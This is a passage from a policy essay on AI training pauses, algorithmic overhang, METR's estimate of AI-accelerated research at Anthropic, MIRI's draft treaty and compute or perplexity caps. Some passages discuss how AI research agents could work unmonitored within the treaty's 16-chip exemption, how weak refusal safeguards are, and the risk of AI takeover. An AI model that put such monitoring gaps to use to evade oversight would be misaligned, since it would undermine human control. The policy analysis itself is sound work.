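where both inputs start at 1. As labour grows without limit, the first term shrinks to nothing, but the second stays where it was. With a tenth of the compute, progress can never exceed 1 ÷ 4.5, or 22% of its former speed, however many brilliant researchers the developer has. They would have plenty of ideas and no way of finding out which ones work.

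| Assumption | Speed after a tenfold cut in research compute | Labour needed to recover full speed |
|---|---|---|
| labour^0.7 × compute^0.3 | 50% | 2.7× |
| labour^0.55 × compute^0.45 | 35% | 6.6× |
| labour^0.3 × compute^0.7 | 20% | About 215× |
| Poor substitutes, as in the formula above | 20% | No amount is enough |

Greenblatt leans towards the kind of formula in the first three rows, but only for changes in compute of less than about thirtyfold, and was thinking of increases. The effect of a deep cut could be closer to the last row. For example, a lab with very little compute might be unable to run any experiment large enough to be informative.

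An ordinary training pause would not cut research compute tenfold. If it freed enough chips to double research compute, the formula implies that algorithmic progress would speed up by 37%. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to growth in training compute. By those figures, a pause that stopped training runs from growing but left research untouched would preserve two thirds of the former pace of AI progress. If research compute were also cut tenfold, about a quarter of that former pace would remain.

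### Can AI researchers replace lost compute?

AI can also supply the labour in these formulas. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on training compute, staffing, AI use and the benchmark scores of released and unreleased models.

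Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said that this evidence could help other developers.

The public part of METR's analysis uses an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise its evaluators. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that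 other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

METR credits AI with perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. It thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. METR also reported seeing no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found this conclusion unsurprising. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

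If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must be improving about 2 to 3 times as fast. Better algorithms in turn depend on both labour and research compute. If the two matter about equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that number, or 4× to 9×. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10× because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic employees have informally reported a similar figure, about 12×.

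This calculation holds research compute to its normal growth. Karthik Tadepalli thinks that is a mistake. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute, since each unit of compute now tests better ideas or tests them sooner. In Greenblatt's model, if AI multiplies labour by K and compute costs the same per unit however much a company uses, the best response is to multiply research compute by K as well:

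K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

On a logarithmic scale, labour then accounts for 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI and 36% to the extra compute. The other 20% is still due to unrelated causes, as before.

Tadepalli inferred the growth in research compute from what a sensible company would do rather than observing it, but it is plausible. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That spending covers training and serving customers as well as research. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but that does not rule out growth in research compute.

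The assumption about cost is weaker, because a company that wants more chips for research has to outbid others or take them from its own customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports Tadepalli's answer that the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling before AI's share returned to 80%. One employee METR interviewed also said that writing code was no longer a bottleneck, which left only ideas and compute.

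The disagreement is partly about which gains to credit to AI. METR may have included the benefits of extra compute that was worth buying only because AI had made researchers faster. Separating the gains from faster labour from the gains from extra compute matters for a policy that restricts research compute. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the overall pace with no extra research compute takes a 5.3-fold speedup in labour. If compute rises in step with labour, both need to grow only 2.5-fold. If a lab had a tenth of the research compute it had before AI began to help, a 10× labour speedup, as Cotra suggests, would still let it make algorithmic progress 26% faster than it did before that help. With a 2.5× speedup, it would progress at only 59% of its earlier speed.

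AI researchers can replace some lost compute, but the public evidence doesn't show that they could make up for a tenfold reduction. METR did not expect a shortage of compute for experiments in the coming year, though its forecast was for a company that was free to buy more.

### Automated research while a pause is in force

A training pause normally lets companies keep running the models they already have. Those models can write code, design experiments and analyse the results, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though the estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. A ban on new training runs would also free chips to run more copies, although the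 copies and their experiments would compete for that hardware.

In 2023, critics of a pause could assume that human researchers would keep working at roughly their usual speed. If a pause began in late 2026, research would probably already be much faster, and companies would have a strong incentive to use their best models for algorithmic research, the only route to progress that would still be legal.

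The speedup might fade, however. As Cotra points out, each new improvement takes more work than the last, so AI assistance has to keep getting stronger to maintain the faster pace. Without a pause, each new model provides stronger assistance. Under a strict limit, the best available model would stay the same for some time, and research would gradually slow as the easier ideas ran out.

How long a training limit interrupted the feedback loop, in which AI research assistants help build better ones, would depend on the threshold. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. If the limit were set at that level, Anthropic could keep training such models, and each improvement in its methods could produce a better research assistant, so the loop would continue with little interruption. If the limit were a hundred times lower, new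 models would have to catch up with those developers already had before automated research could produce stronger automated researchers. A developer might shorten the wait by training an existing large model further, unless the rules counted that model's original training compute towards the limit.

### Would a pause redirect talent towards efficiency?

Some critics expect a pause to speed up algorithmic research because companies that can't compete on scale would compete on efficiency. Engineers who now build larger and larger training runs would move to improving methods. Greenblatt's formula gives a rough upper bound for this effect. If the number of people looking for better algorithms rose by 50%, progress would speed up by at most 25% (1.5^0.55 ≈ 1.25). The true figure would be lower, because Redwood Research counts labour as the speed of each researcher, and hiring 50% more people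 helps much less than making everyone work 1.5 times as fast.

People who argue that finding better algorithms doesn't require large amounts of computing power usually cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that US export controls kept from buying the best chips. DeepSeek still made large gains in efficiency. The final training run of its 671-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-V3, took 2.788 million hours of chip time, while Meta used about 30.84 million hours, on more powerful chips, to train the largest LLaMA 3.1 model. Josephson credits DeepSeek's result to three methods: a mixture-of-experts design, a form of attention that needs less memory, and arithmetic at lower precision.

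DeepSeek's case is weaker evidence that scarcity caused those gains. Companies with plenty of chips also want efficient methods, since halving the cost of a model lets them train a better one for the same money. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that every leading company regularly finds such savings, mostly of about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and very occasionally 10×. Nobody knows what DeepSeek would have discovered with unlimited chips. Josephson also notes that DeepSeek's most valuable methods work best at scale, and a run of 2.8 million chip-hours is far beyond what most researchers can afford.

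Developers with few chips can also learn from richer rivals, an advantage that a worldwide pause would remove. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways they can keep up: invent better methods faster, copy their rivals' methods, or train on text that their rivals' models produce. Only the first can put them ahead. During a pause that bound everyone, copying would stop helping once a small developer had caught up, because no richer lab would be testing new methods at greater scale. Researchers redirected to algorithms would then have to produce original ideas. Companies like DeepSeek offer little evidence of how quickly they would do so, because these companies have always followed labs that kept advancing.

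## Can governments detect or restrict research on algorithms?

A pause that only limits training runs would leave thousands of people free to look for better methods. Governments could restrict that research too, but the overhang objection assumes they couldn't enforce the restriction, because ideas leave no trace for inspectors to find. How far this is true depends on the kind of research.

Most of the detailed work on this subject comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of thinking. Its researchers want a halt to be workable, which is a reason to treat their estimates with care, although they also describe in some detail how their proposals could fail.

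### What an inspector could observe

A researcher can devise a new training rule with a pencil or an ordinary laptop, so inspectors who count chips or watch data centres will not detect theoretical work. That work still leaves traces, such as notes, messages, publications and job changes. But theory alone seldom shows that a training method works, so most ideas need testing.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the computing used for the experiments in each original paper. About half of the innovations took less hardware than eight H100 chips, or roughly 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025, which is a lot for a hobbyist but very little for a company or university. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took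 even less, about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, which a single H100 doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second could repeat in 28 hours.

A quarter of the innovations took almost no FLOP to develop. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so researchers can test them without training a whole model. The work can still require a lot of hardware for a short time. Developing ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's memory needs over many chips, required the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

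In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher (2026) considers a cluster of eight H100s "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters. This applies only to privately held chips, because a researcher who rents eight H100s in a known data centre leaves records with its owner.

An experiment on hundreds or thousands of chips is much harder to hide, because it needs a building, a large power supply and expensive purchases. Scher expects that anyone trying to push the frontier will need experiments of this kind, since many ideas that do well in small tests fail in large ones. The trend in Barnett's data is consistent with this. The total computing used for each innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that used almost no FLOP. If that continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would take around 10^24 FLOP, and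 the typical cluster would hold about 1,000 H100s.

However, that trend comes from years when leading labs had plenty of chips. Barnett expects researchers with fewer chips to run smaller tests and abandon unpromising ones sooner. The figures also leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so finding a good method has taken more compute than the published experiments used.

| Activity | What it needs | What outsiders can observe | Is it unmonitorable? |
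|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | People and ordinary computers | Publications, job changes, written records, tips from colleagues | Yes, for anyone who only tracks chips |
| Small experiments | A few chips, up to about 16 H100s | The same, plus some chip purchases and rentals | Mostly, if the chips are in private hands |
| Large experiments | Hundreds or thousands of chips | Buildings, power use, chip shipments, the code on monitored machines | No, though a state might conceal a site |

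### The research rules in MIRI's draft treaty

In November 2025, MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that would restrict research as well as training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think that a long halt can't work without it. Ordinary algorithmic progress would steadily erode the limits on training. A single discovery could also bring two years of progress at once and with little warning, as they think the transformer did. A quite different approach to AI might need far less computing from the start.

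The United States and China would lead the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. The agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, and would cap further training of an existing model at 10^23 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to show inspectors all of its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.

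The draft also requires owners to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s, again at 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, would need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring is therefore poorly suited to an illegal large run, but it would still be useful for research because it could perform 10^21 FLOP of experiments in less than two days.

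The limits on chips and training do not cover small experiments, so the draft has separate rules for research. They would restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train one model across scattered sites, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and better AI chips. Officials would class each restricted topic as either controlled (allowed under monitoring) or banned. Countries would have to prevent banned research and could not fund, host, publish or teach it.

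Research on particular applications would stay legal, and the draft encourages it in areas such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. The technical body could also exempt some activities, such as safety evaluations and self-driving cars, from the limits on training.

The draft links the two sets of rules through a list of approved methods. Any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may use only methods on the list, and inspectors would check the code for others. Somebody who discovered a better method on a hidden cluster could not use it on the large monitored ones, where it would be most valuable. Scher considers this one of the most useful checks available. An unfamiliar method in the code would also be evidence of banned research.

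This list would keep developers from using better methods in legal models during the pause, so the limit would stay effective for longer. Any methods discovered in secret would go unused until the restrictions ended. The agreement would reduce both the number of new methods discovered and the share of them used during the pause, so the final overhang could be larger or smaller than under a simple pause, depending on how much secret research takes place.

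Research that serves both safety and capability is a harder problem. Training a model on human ratings of its answers began partly as safety research but became a standard way to turn language models into useful products. Work on understanding how a network computes its answers could also suggest a more efficient design. The draft doesn't fully solve this problem, and perhaps no draft could. The controlled category lets officials allow such work under supervision, and safety researchers could continue studying existing models. But officials would have to judge in advance what a project might lead to, which Scher admits is inherently difficult. Being too strict would slow the safety research that a pause is supposed to make time for, while being too lenient could let efficiency research continue under the label of safety research.

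### Monitoring people

Since small experiments are hard to find, enforcement would depend mostly on watching the people who might run them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred of them are critical to frontier work. They quote the head of an Amazon research lab, who would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. Watching a wider group would quickly become unmanageable, since around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, the main chip companies employ about a million, and millions more know the basics of machine learning.

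The treaty would focus on people who used to work on restricted topics or now work on closely related ones. American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers, and each researcher's home country could supervise the interview. Governments could also track where they live and work. Auditors from the two countries would work inside organisations whose permitted work resembles banned research.

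In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) describe four ways to restrict research and assess the technology for each. They see no technological obstacle to tracking key researchers. They think that banning specific lines of research and monitoring researchers' computers and activities would both take significant work before they were practical. The fourth measure is to state in a model's specification, the document that describes how it should behave, that it must not help with such research. They see no technological obstacle to this either, though enforcing the instruction is harder than writing it. Scher notes that the available methods for making a model refuse a task, or for removing the skill altogether, all have serious robustness problems.

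In the 2026 paper, Scher lists 28 measures and expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways to find secret projects. For known companies, Scher prefers automated checks, in which an AI system reads the company's code and reports only whether it breaks the rules, so that inspectors don't see trade secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible in under a year. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers a model for the incentives. It pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

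A ban can also deter people nobody is watching, because most researchers want a legal career and most investors avoid companies whose main activity is a crime. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, from 6× a year to a tenth of that speed, a hundredfold safety margin would last 26 years instead of 2.6.

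Contrary to the overhang objection, governments could restrict research on algorithms even without being able to detect it. Most frontier research now happens in a few large companies with known staff and addresses, and a government could stop those companies from doing it even if it never found a hidden cluster.

### Secret state programmes and automated research

A ban would have much less effect on governments that choose to break it, because they can protect their researchers from prosecution. Peter Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that so few people can advance the frontier that a state would struggle to recruit many of them unnoticed. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and governments may not let foreigners inspect classified programmes. Barnett points out that the lack of inspections would be a problem even if no secret programme existed, because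 rivals couldn't be sure of that.

MIRI's draft only partly solves this. Its members could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. However, the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus. The United States and China would initially be the council's only members, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, though, and both countries would keep their intelligence services.

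AI systems that can do research are a greater threat to the whole approach. A secret project currently needs both skilled people and chips, and the people are easier for governments to find. If a model can do the research, the project needs only a copy of the model and a few chips to run it, even if the model took 10,000 or more chips to train. A team of AI systems could then do research unmonitored within the treaty's 16-chip exemption.

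When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for their use in research to matter much. By late 2026, AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, so a treaty that began now would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones.

Automation also has one advantage for inspectors, because few people would object to constant surveillance of an AI system, whereas doing the same to a scientist raises serious legal and moral problems. Data-centre owners could screen every request to a model for banned research, and many AI companies already screen for other dangerous uses. But this works only on monitored chips, and Scher thinks it would give high confidence only if inspectors covered virtually every cluster that could run such a model.

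Barnett considers several ways governments could lose control of AI development and rates how easily they could recover from each. A state that refuses inspections can later allow them. But a failed restriction on research would be difficult to repair, and continued algorithmic progress is "almost impossible" to reverse, because nobody can make people forget a method. Developing a model that can do research is just as hard to reverse, because governments cannot reliably verify that a developer has deleted every copy.

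### What earlier restrictions on knowledge achieved

Nuclear physics is the closest precedent for keeping research secret. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Secrecy did not stop Soviet spies from obtaining the bomb's design during the war, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

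Later controls concentrated more on materials. A country that understands how a bomb works still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large plants to make and which inspectors can measure. The Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on such inspections, and Scher and colleagues note that people generally credit it with limiting the number of nuclear states. India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining the treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. Large clusters of AI chips are expensive and visible, as uranium plants are. Small experiments don't need such clusters, so the nuclear record is more encouraging for limits on training than for limits on research.

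Biological research resembles AI research in that small laboratories can do it and most of it is legitimate. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits countries from developing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned the programme's real extent only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections, until the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial and military secrets. The Soviet case supports Scher's high opinion of informants, but it suggests that a state can hide a very large programme for more than a decade.

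The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because tests there were hard to detect. The nuclear powers moved their tests underground and went on developing weapons. A pause on AI training that doesn't cover small experiments would similarly allow algorithmic research to continue.

Short voluntary pauses have worked better. In 1974, biologists agreed to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and resumed about a year later under new safety rules. In 2014, the US government paused funding for some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. Matthew Barnett, the critic of open-ended pauses, lists both in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* among the moratoriums that governments or scientists quickly lifted. Scientists largely complied without inspectors, but they expected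 to return to their work soon, and no company stood to lose a fortune by waiting.

The history of cryptography suggests that research with many civilian uses is hard to restrict. Until 1996, the United States controlled encryption as a weapon, and over the decades its agencies have issued hundreds of orders to keep cryptography patents secret. But researchers elsewhere kept working, businesses needed the technology, and strong encryption is now standard on the internet. AI research has even more commercial value, and far more people already know how to do it.

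None of these cases combined a long ban on widely known and profitable research with effective inspection. They suggest that governments can slow such research and sometimes stop it briefly, but that a determined state can continue it anyway.

### Scientific freedom and the fear of tyranny

A ban on research burdens scientists more than a ban on large training runs does. Under MIRI's draft, a professor could break the law by teaching a class. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could widen the definition of restricted research immediately, and the change could stand for up to thirty days before the Executive Council had to approve it. For cases that call for severe penalties, Scher and colleagues suggest the 1946 nuclear law as a possible model, which allowed the death penalty for people who leaked secrets with treasonous intent.

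Such a ban might also be unconstitutional in the United States. In 1979, the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Courts have therefore never settled whether the government may keep ideas secret that private citizens worked out for themselves. A ban on AI research would raise the same question for a much larger field, in which people normally publish their results.

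In the 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose argues that a global pause is unlikely to work, and that a successful one would do more harm than good. In Belrose's view, the institutions needed to enforce it would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. This argument is stronger if the pause also covers research, because governments would then have to monitor people and their ideas as well as data centers.

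MIRI's researchers accept part of this. Barnett and colleagues describe their measures as a significant expansion of government authority over AI, and Scher warns that governments could use them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. They reply that the alternative is worse. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, Scher and colleagues expect between one and ten people to control the most powerful technology in history, with little to stop them from keeping that power permanently.

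MIRI's own earlier comparison supports this reply less than one might expect. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates four possible futures for the risk that the world locks in a harmful regime, such as a lasting dictatorship. It rates that risk as high in a government race for AI dominance, and as medium both under an international halt and in a world like the present one, where governments regulate AI companies lightly. Barnett and Scher still prefer the halt because they think it greatly reduces other dangers, above all the loss of control over AI, and because they don't expect light regulation to last.

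Much therefore depends on how likely a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI is. Someone who puts it at 1% might reasonably refuse even a small extra risk of permanent dictatorship, but the same risk might be worth taking at 10%, the figure MIRI uses in its argument.

The threat to liberty also depends on which measures governments choose. Protecting whistleblowers threatens almost nobody. Auditors inside a few AI companies would resemble the inspectors that the US nuclear regulator has stationed at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. Tracking where thousands of scientists are would be much more intrusive, and monitoring home computers would affect nearly everyone.

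Scher and colleagues argue for restricting research early, before better methods let ordinary computers train dangerous models, because they think monitoring home computers would be morally undesirable even if it were possible. On this view, limits on a few thousand specialists now would spare the public much wider surveillance later. But a government could extend a system built for those specialists to many more people. MIRI intends its agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades, and the safeguards against abuse would have to survive every change of government in that time.

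## Would it help to limit research computing or model capability instead?

Large experiments run in data centres, whose owners can record what each chip is doing. A government that can't or doesn't want to police ideas could limit the compute that companies use to test them. It could also limit how capable models may become, regardless of how developers build them. Two proposals from November 2026 take these approaches. Both are forms of pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier AI development without stopping it.

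### A cap on the share of compute for research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish how they use their compute and move most of it from work that makes AI more capable to serving customers or safety research. Larsen and Dean work at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. A training pause limits individual training runs, but this plan would limit all of a company's training and experiments combined, so it would also slow the search for better algorithms.

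An edition of Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) with technical supplements describes the procedure in detail. A company would begin by logging every job on its chips in a database, with the hours used, the type of chip and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the log would also include the code, the data and any further jobs or AI agents that the job launched. For customer use, it would include the model, the amount of text and whether the company later trains on the conversation.

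The company would then convert hours on different chips to a common unit, such as hours on an H100. AI systems and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. Capability work includes experimenting with algorithms and data, producing and filtering training data, training more capable models, and using AI inside the company to help with any of these. The company would also estimate how much of its hardware sat idle.

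Finally, the company would publish the share of compute that went to each use, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods and an estimated error rate. It would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capability work, with bigger projects more likely to be chosen. An independent auditor would check the whole disclosure.

Larsen and Dean illustrate the result with an imaginary company before and after it slows down.

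| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability work, including customer conversations used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Some research improves both safety and capability, and Dean and Larsen would count all of it as capability work. They admit that they can't define the boundary precisely and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't make large capability gains with compute on the permitted side.

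### What a 15% cap would achieve

Larsen and Dean propose a cap of 15%. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (extremely fast progress driven by AI systems that improve AI) by one year. They don't think a year is enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a stricter and more durable policy. They published the plan quickly because they thought the situation was urgent, and they are not very confident in any of its details.

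A simple calculation makes a delay of about a year look plausible. In Greenblatt's model of labour and research compute, the 4.4-fold cut from 66% to 15% would roughly halve the speed of algorithmic progress if researchers kept working at the same pace. But the cap applies to a share of a growing total. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. After a year of such growth, 15% of the new total would equal 60% of the original total, almost as much as the 66% the company used for capability work before. At that growth rate, research compute would always be about 13 months behind where it would have been without the cap. To slow research further, governments or companies would have to keep lowering the percentage. Companies could also buy more chips with the money earned by those moved to serving customers.

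Dean and Larsen concede that their basic procedure would not be reliable enough if companies had strong reasons to understate their research. With additional checks, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6%, though this is a forecast about a system that companies have yet to build. If the 6% means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows. In Greenblatt's model, the extra compute would make algorithmic progress about 16% faster, so an error of this size would weaken the cap without making it useless.

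To give companies a reason to report honestly, Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move them to financial statements or a regulation with serious penalties. They expect executives and directors to check their figures carefully once false ones carry a legal risk.

The audits would also be useful under other policies. Larsen and Dean point out that any real slowdown must either reduce something that AI development needs, such as compute or labour, or make developers use it less efficiently. Either way, outsiders need to know that a company is not exempting some of its chips from the rules. A company that slowed down voluntarily could use an audit to prove it to competitors, who might then be more willing to slow down too.

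### Theory and unaudited research

The plan doesn't cover theory, because an idea worked out on paper uses no chip-hours. It also doesn't cover universities, small companies or foreign developers outside the audit. These gaps matter because about half of the published innovations that Peter Barnett examined took less hardware than eight H100s.

Even inside an audited company, a cap would barely affect small experiments. A company with 100,000 H100s could still use 15,000 of them for capability work, enough to run almost 1,900 eight-chip experiments at once. Its researchers would have to give up larger tests or run fewer of them. The plan would therefore slow progress most if good ideas are hard to recognise at small scale, and the evidence for that is mixed.

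Compute reallocation also creates its own overhang. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, acknowledge that companies could move their chips back to capability research when the cap ended, causing a spike in progress. In the example above, a company that had cut its share to 15% could more than quadruple its research compute without buying any chips. However, it would have found fewer new methods in the meantime than under an ordinary training pause.

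### A limit on how well models predict text

Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down together, but nobody had settled how to measure their speed (KIberblick, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, 2026). In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after pre-training. Developers would agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specified milestone.

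Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The tester gives the model a text and looks up the probability that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is the log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Suppose a model assigned probabilities of 50%, 25% and 40% to the correct tokens in a three-token text. Its log-perplexity would be about 1.0, whereas a perfect predictor's would be zero.

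OpenAI tests its models on some of its own source code, which it keeps out of their training data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The drop from 0.99 to 0.76 corresponds to an increase in the typical probability of the correct token from 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70.

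A perplexity limit would account for gains from better pre-training algorithms, which a FLOP limit does not. Suppose governments ban training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and pre-training then becomes six times as efficient. Developers could legally train a model that would once have taken 6 × 10^26 FLOP. If governments had instead banned any model that predicts text better than the original 10^26 FLOP model, developers would have to stop after about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Governments would have to keep tightening a FLOP limit to offset progress in pre-training, but they would not have to do this with a perplexity limit.

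More efficient use of compute seems to account for a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. For this reason, a commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than compute alone.

### How a perplexity limit stores up progress

Blocking the use of better algorithms doesn't stop anyone from discovering them. Developers can put a more efficient method into a legal model straight away under a FLOP limit, but can use it only to save money under a perplexity limit. If pre-training methods improved 6× a year for two years, developers would have a 36-fold gain in efficiency that they hadn't fully used in any model.

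Larsen and colleagues consider this a significant algorithmic overhang. Somebody could leak or steal the unused methods, which would help other developers. A company that broke the limit, or any company if the limit was relaxed, could catch up very quickly and perhaps return close to the original trend. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports Anthropic's similar concern that companies could spend the time under a limit finding better ways to train models.

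| Limit | Progress that can still reach legal models | What can accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP in a single training run | Better algorithms of every kind | Chips, and methods that work best in larger runs |
| Share of compute for capability work | Every kind, but more slowly | Chips that companies can return to research |
| Perplexity | Better training after pre-training | Unused pre-training methods, and chips |

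Unlike a FLOP limit, a perplexity limit therefore doesn't weaken as algorithms improve, but it creates a larger algorithmic overhang. It needs to be paired with either a policy to slow algorithmic research or a plan to relax the limit gradually.

### OpenAI's sudden improvement in 2026

To support the proposal, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the scores, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times.

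Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken OpenAI almost three years at the earlier rate, but would take less than five months at the later rate. The second line covers less than a year, though, so it is a weak basis for a forecast. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI trends, suspects that the shape of the curve comes partly from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

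In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pre-training. Greg Brockman, its president, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pre-training problems, applied the methods it had accumulated and then trained larger models with compute it already had. gw doesn't claim to know this is right, but thinks METR should have considered it as the default explanation.

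If gw is right, OpenAI went through a small version of the overhang that critics of a pause expect, because it had the methods and chips for a large training run before it did one. Yet overall capability did not jump in the same way. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, nor METR's own index shows a break in trend at that time. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI kept improving its models through later stages of training while pre-training stood still. If so, a pause that also blocked those improvements could be followed by a larger jump.

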